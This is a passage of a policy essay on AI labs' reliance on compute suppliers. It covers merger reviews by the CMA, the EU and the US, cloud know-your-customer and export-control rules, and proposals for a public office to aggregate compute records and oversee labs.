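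What a lab would lose if a supplier left also depends on how much capacity the lab could replace, which the index does not measure. If the largest of the four suppliers leaves, taking 40 points of capacity, and the lab can replace only 15 within six months, it has 60 + 15 = 75 points, a loss of 25%. A lab that lost its only supplier and replaced the same 15 points would lose 85%. The lab with four suppliers could probably keep serving its customers by postponing a training run, while the other would have to turn most of them away.

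Financial guarantees can also link suppliers that look separate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Several developers are building them, and the cloud company Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying, and at one site it could take over the lease. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion of debt that pays for Anthropic's TPU systems, and it could take over the lease on those systems if Anthropic defaulted. So although Anthropic has several landlords, Google and Broadcom, which already supply it, could end up controlling much of the capacity if the payments stopped.

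### What diversification costs

When a lab supports another kind of chip, it divides its engineers' time, since those improving performance on Trainium can't also be improving it on TPUs. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and moves 30% of its work to a new chip, where less polished software wastes 10% of the chips' time. The lab loses $300 million of compute a year, on top of what it pays the engineers. Anthropic can afford that, but a lab a tenth of its size would need nearly as many engineers to write the same routines, so independence would cost it a much larger share of its revenue.

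Moving between clouds that use the same chips is easier, but Gambacorta and Shreeti point out that cloud companies charge customers to take their data out and restrict how customers can use some software. They think reducing these barriers could help a lot.

Spreading compute across suppliers makes outages less harmful but theft of a model's weights more likely. An outage at one of four suppliers stops only part of a lab's work, whereas a thief who gets into one of them may be able to copy the whole model. If each supplier had an independent 2% chance a year of a breach that exposed the weights, using four suppliers instead of one would raise the lab's yearly risk to nearly 8%. The lab could keep its newest models at the best-protected sites, but then it would again depend on the owners of those sites.

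New suppliers may also be rivals, as Microsoft and SpaceX are to Anthropic, because few other companies have a gigawatt of spare computing capacity. A take-or-pay contract with a new supplier would add to the fixed bills that make a safety pause expensive.

### What merger review has achieved

Governments could also limit suppliers' influence directly. Competition regulators have mainly used merger review, which was not designed for this purpose. Britain's CMA can review a partnership only if one company has gained enough influence over the other and the business is large enough in Britain. It examined four partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies and did not open an in-depth investigation into any of them.

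ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* reported that Anthropic's British revenue and the two companies' combined market share were too small. The CMA had already cleared Microsoft's partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google had not gained the ability to materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy, according to the East Anglian Daily Times. Data Phoenix's *The UK's CMA closed its investigation on the Alphabet Google Anthropic partnership* adds that the CMA found Anthropic did not depend too much on Google's infrastructure. The CMA made that finding before Anthropic promised Google at least $121.3 billion.

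ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported that the CMA had suspected Microsoft of gaining more control over OpenAI by helping to bring back Sam Altman. After a 15-month inquiry, the CMA decided that Microsoft's "material influence" had not grown into control, so it had no power to go further. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* notes that important terms of the partnership changed during the inquiry. The inquiry may have encouraged those changes, though OpenAI's enormous demand for compute explains them at least as well.

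CCIA (2024), the trade association that includes Amazon and Google, had warned the CMA against doing too much, arguing that Amazon could not steer Anthropic's strategy with a minority stake and no exclusivity. Civil society groups including Article 19 (2024) had urged it to act early, because breaking up a monopoly later is slow and expensive. The CMA did not fully side with either. It said its Microsoft-OpenAI decision was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise" (National Technology News, *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*).

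Anthropic is now probably large enough for the CMA to review new investments in it. The revenue threshold was £70 million at the time of the earlier investments and has since risen to £100 million, while Anthropic took in $17.0 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. But the CMA normally has only four months to act after a completed deal becomes known, so it cannot easily review the earlier investments. Its legal test is also not much use against self-censorship, because the test depends on a supplier having influence over a lab's commercial policy, and a lab can censor itself without that influence.

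The European Commission similarly concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024. The United States has had more success against an outright purchase. When Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm, the FTC argued that Nvidia could then deny rivals access to Arm's designs, as Aguirre recounts. The companies abandoned the deal in 2022. Merger review can therefore stop a supplier from buying a company that its rivals need, but it has done little about contracts and minority stakes.

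### Contracts, public computers and retaliation

A government could ban exclusive supply deals or limit the rights that suppliers get when they invest. In 2024, for example, Amazon could consult with Anthropic and advise it on key business issues, according to UKTN's *CMA says Amazon's Anthropic deal does not merit further investigation* (2024). The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* explains that Amazon was also entitled to notice of any change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. None of the three governments has banned such terms. The European Commission questioned Microsoft and OpenAI about exclusivity in 2024, but the companies ended the exclusivity themselves.

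The United States came closest to forcing a supplier to give up its ownership stakes in labs. In November 2024, after winning its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it and competition in AI. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments. Anthropic apparently feared losing Google's money more than Google's influence, although someone who thinks suppliers control labs would also expect Anthropic to object.

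The EU has done the most to make switching cloud providers easier. Its Data Act, as passed in 2023, lets customers start moving to another provider with at most two months' notice and, from January 2027, bans charges for the move. But a provider may still charge a customer for ending a fixed-term contract early, so the law would do little for a lab that had promised to pay until 2036. In Britain, a separate CMA inquiry into cloud computing recommended in July 2025 that the regulator consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

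Requiring companies to disclose their contracts would be cheaper. American securities law already requires listed companies to disclose some terms, but it allowed Anthropic to redact the targets it must meet to receive more of Google's and Amazon's money, and it does not require OpenAI to publish its supply contracts while the company is private. British and EU regulators can demand contracts during an investigation, but they usually release only summaries. A rule focused on suppliers' leverage could keep prices secret but require companies to disclose exit rights, conditions on investment and anything that restricts what a lab may say.

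Public compute is still far too small to replace a lab's suppliers. Britain opened Isambard-AI, its most powerful public AI computer, in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic gained access to about 60 times as many through SpaceX a year later. If Isambard-AI ran at 40% of its peak speed and did nothing else, it would take about 17 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run that SB 1047 covered. Since 2024, the United States has run a pilot that shares computing with researchers, and the EU announced plans in 2025 for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Public computers could help academics study models without a company's permission. But a frontier lab that relied on them would depend on a government, which Anthropic may not want after its dispute with the Pentagon.

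None of the three governments has a law that specifically protects labs from retaliation by suppliers. The nearest examples come from the food trade, where big buyers can punish small producers. A 2019 EU directive bans large buyers from retaliating commercially against producers who complain to the authorities, and Britain has had an adjudicator for disputes between supermarkets and their suppliers since 2013. A law for labs would have to protect political advocacy as well as complaints, and a court would have to decide whether a supplier delivered chips late because of the lab's position on a bill or because of a shortage.

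It would be easier to require large suppliers to give a reason and long notice before they withdraw capacity. This would reduce SpaceX's leverage over Anthropic, but Elon Musk wanted a short contract and might not have rented out the chips at all under such a rule.

### The case for a few large providers

Regulators can question three cloud companies more easily than three hundred. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute providers should help governments enforce rules on frontier AI, much as banks help them detect money laundering. They propose four roles for these companies:

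| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Protect models and the machines that run them | Stop thieves from copying weights |
| Record-keeper | Store basic information about who uses how much compute | Help investigators trace a harmful model to its developer |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and some of what they report | Confirm that a lab has reported a large training run |
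| Enforcer | Limit or end access for customers that break the rules | Refuse to run an unlicensed model |

Providers could do much of this without reading a lab's data. They already count chip-hours for billing, and they can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to distinguish training from serving customers and to estimate how many operations a job used. It is not enough to check which data a lab trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a lab prove such facts without revealing anything else, but the technique was not ready when they wrote.

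Companies that train models in their own data centres would have the same duties, so Google could not escape them by calling its training internal, although it would then be checking itself. Heim and colleagues expect the scheme to have little effect on competition because it would cover few companies, but they leave a full analysis to others.

Giving suppliers an enforcement role could increase their leverage the most. A cloud company with a duty to cut off dangerous labs could cite that duty to justify cutting off a lab it merely found annoying, and it might be competing with that lab. Record-keeping is much less worrying, because the FTC found that suppliers already know a lot about how much compute their partners use.

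### How a know-your-customer rule would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed plan for record-keeping and checking. The government would first set a threshold, measured in total operations, that only frontier models reach. Egan and Heim suggested roughly the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, reviewed regularly as training methods improve.

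A cloud provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and begin its checks before the customer reached the threshold. It would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors and of anyone who owned at least 25% of it, compare these with government registers, and ask what the compute was for. While the work ran, the provider would check whether it matched the stated purpose. For example, it would look for signs that a customer that had asked to serve a finished model was training a new one.

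The provider would report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The profile could include links to a company under American sanctions, unclear funding or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. The government could then tell the provider to refuse those customers, and the provider would keep records in case of an investigation.

Banks have had to follow similar rules for decades, with mixed results. American regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers avoided the reports by splitting their money into smaller deposits. Compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but cloud companies would have far fewer customers to check.

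A lab could split its work in the same way, and having more suppliers would make this easier. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a lab divides a run of that size among four clouds in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The largest supplier records only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so none has to report the run. Heim and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast a customer can compute, which would catch someone who rents enough chips to reach the threshold but leaves before reaching it. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare records, but warn that American antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

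### What the United States has tried

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, 2024). It would have made them collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and keep the records for at least two years after an account closed. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained certain large models, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The rest of the rule would not have applied once a provider had confirmed that a customer and its owners were American, so it would have done little to oversee OpenAI or Anthropic. The department had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025.

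The Trump administration has since adopted a narrower rule aimed mainly at China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a lot of compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is about 760 H100 chips' worth of compute. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.

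The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among sites that share resources. But a Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators without any of them reaching the threshold. The number of suppliers therefore matters for export controls as well as for safety rules.

The Commerce Department controls the chips here because its authority over cloud services is doubtful. Its export agency has said since 2009 that renting out computing is not an export, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes. The Remote Access Security Act would give the agency clear power over cloud services. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It was still moving through Congress in late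 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Neither the rule nor the bill would require cloud companies to watch for dangerous training by American labs.

### More suppliers may mean faster AI

Having more suppliers could also speed up AI development, which matters to anyone who thinks labs are already moving too fast. Epoch AI found that Anthropic could build faster by using several developers, because each already had land, permits and a connection to the power grid. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same kind of financing for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028.

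How much faster depends on what is scarce. If labs are waiting for power and buildings, another developer with a site adds capacity. If they are waiting for chips from TSMC or for memory, a new cloud company mostly takes chips that another cloud company would have bought. A new chip designer does not solve that problem either unless it finds another manufacturer.

A lab can progress quickly while relying on one supplier. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer that Microsoft, its only cloud provider, had built for it. The machine ranked among the five fastest in the world. Aguirre suggests that a more concentrated market might weaken the race between developers, but that argument is mainly about having fewer labs. Keeping several labs dependent on a few suppliers could leave the race just as intense and give those suppliers more power over it.

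### Keeping the oversight without the leverage

Governments could keep most of the benefits of know-your-customer rules even if labs had many suppliers. Each supplier could send its records to a public office, which would add up each lab's use across all of them. The office could then detect a run that a lab had split among four clouds, and competing suppliers would not have to share information with each other. Because the threshold would be high, the office would need to follow only a few customers.

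The office could also monitor chip supply, which is still concentrated. If TSMC and the chip designers reported where they sent large orders, the government could learn which data centres were able to train frontier models, however many companies owned them. Labs would then have a choice of clouds while the government monitored where the chips went. TSMC is in Taiwan, so the United States would need its cooperation or would have to rely on American chip designers' records.

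Suppliers would need stricter limits on how they could use their new duties. They could keep compliance staff apart from the people who sell cloud services and build models. Aguirre raises a stronger version, unbundling, which governments have used to separate parts of the electricity and railway industries. Vipra and Korinek recommend that governments regulate the makers of leading models somewhat like public utilities, with rules on equal access. A similar rule for compute could require a cloud company to offer comparable terms to comparable labs. The rule would be hard to apply to the largest contracts because they are all different, and regulators would have to decide how much capacity Google could reserve for its own lab.

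The public office, rather than the supplier, would decide when to cut off a lab. A cloud company could no longer use a safety duty as an excuse to break its contract, but officials could abuse this power too. After the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers, one court found that the Pentagon had retaliated, and another upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company. An independent agency that had to give reasons and defend them in court would be safer than a minister acting alone.

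But courts may be too slow when a model is dangerous. The law could allow an emergency order that expires after a few weeks unless a judge renews it. That would limit the damage from a malicious order, but a lab could still lose many of its customers after even a few weeks without compute.
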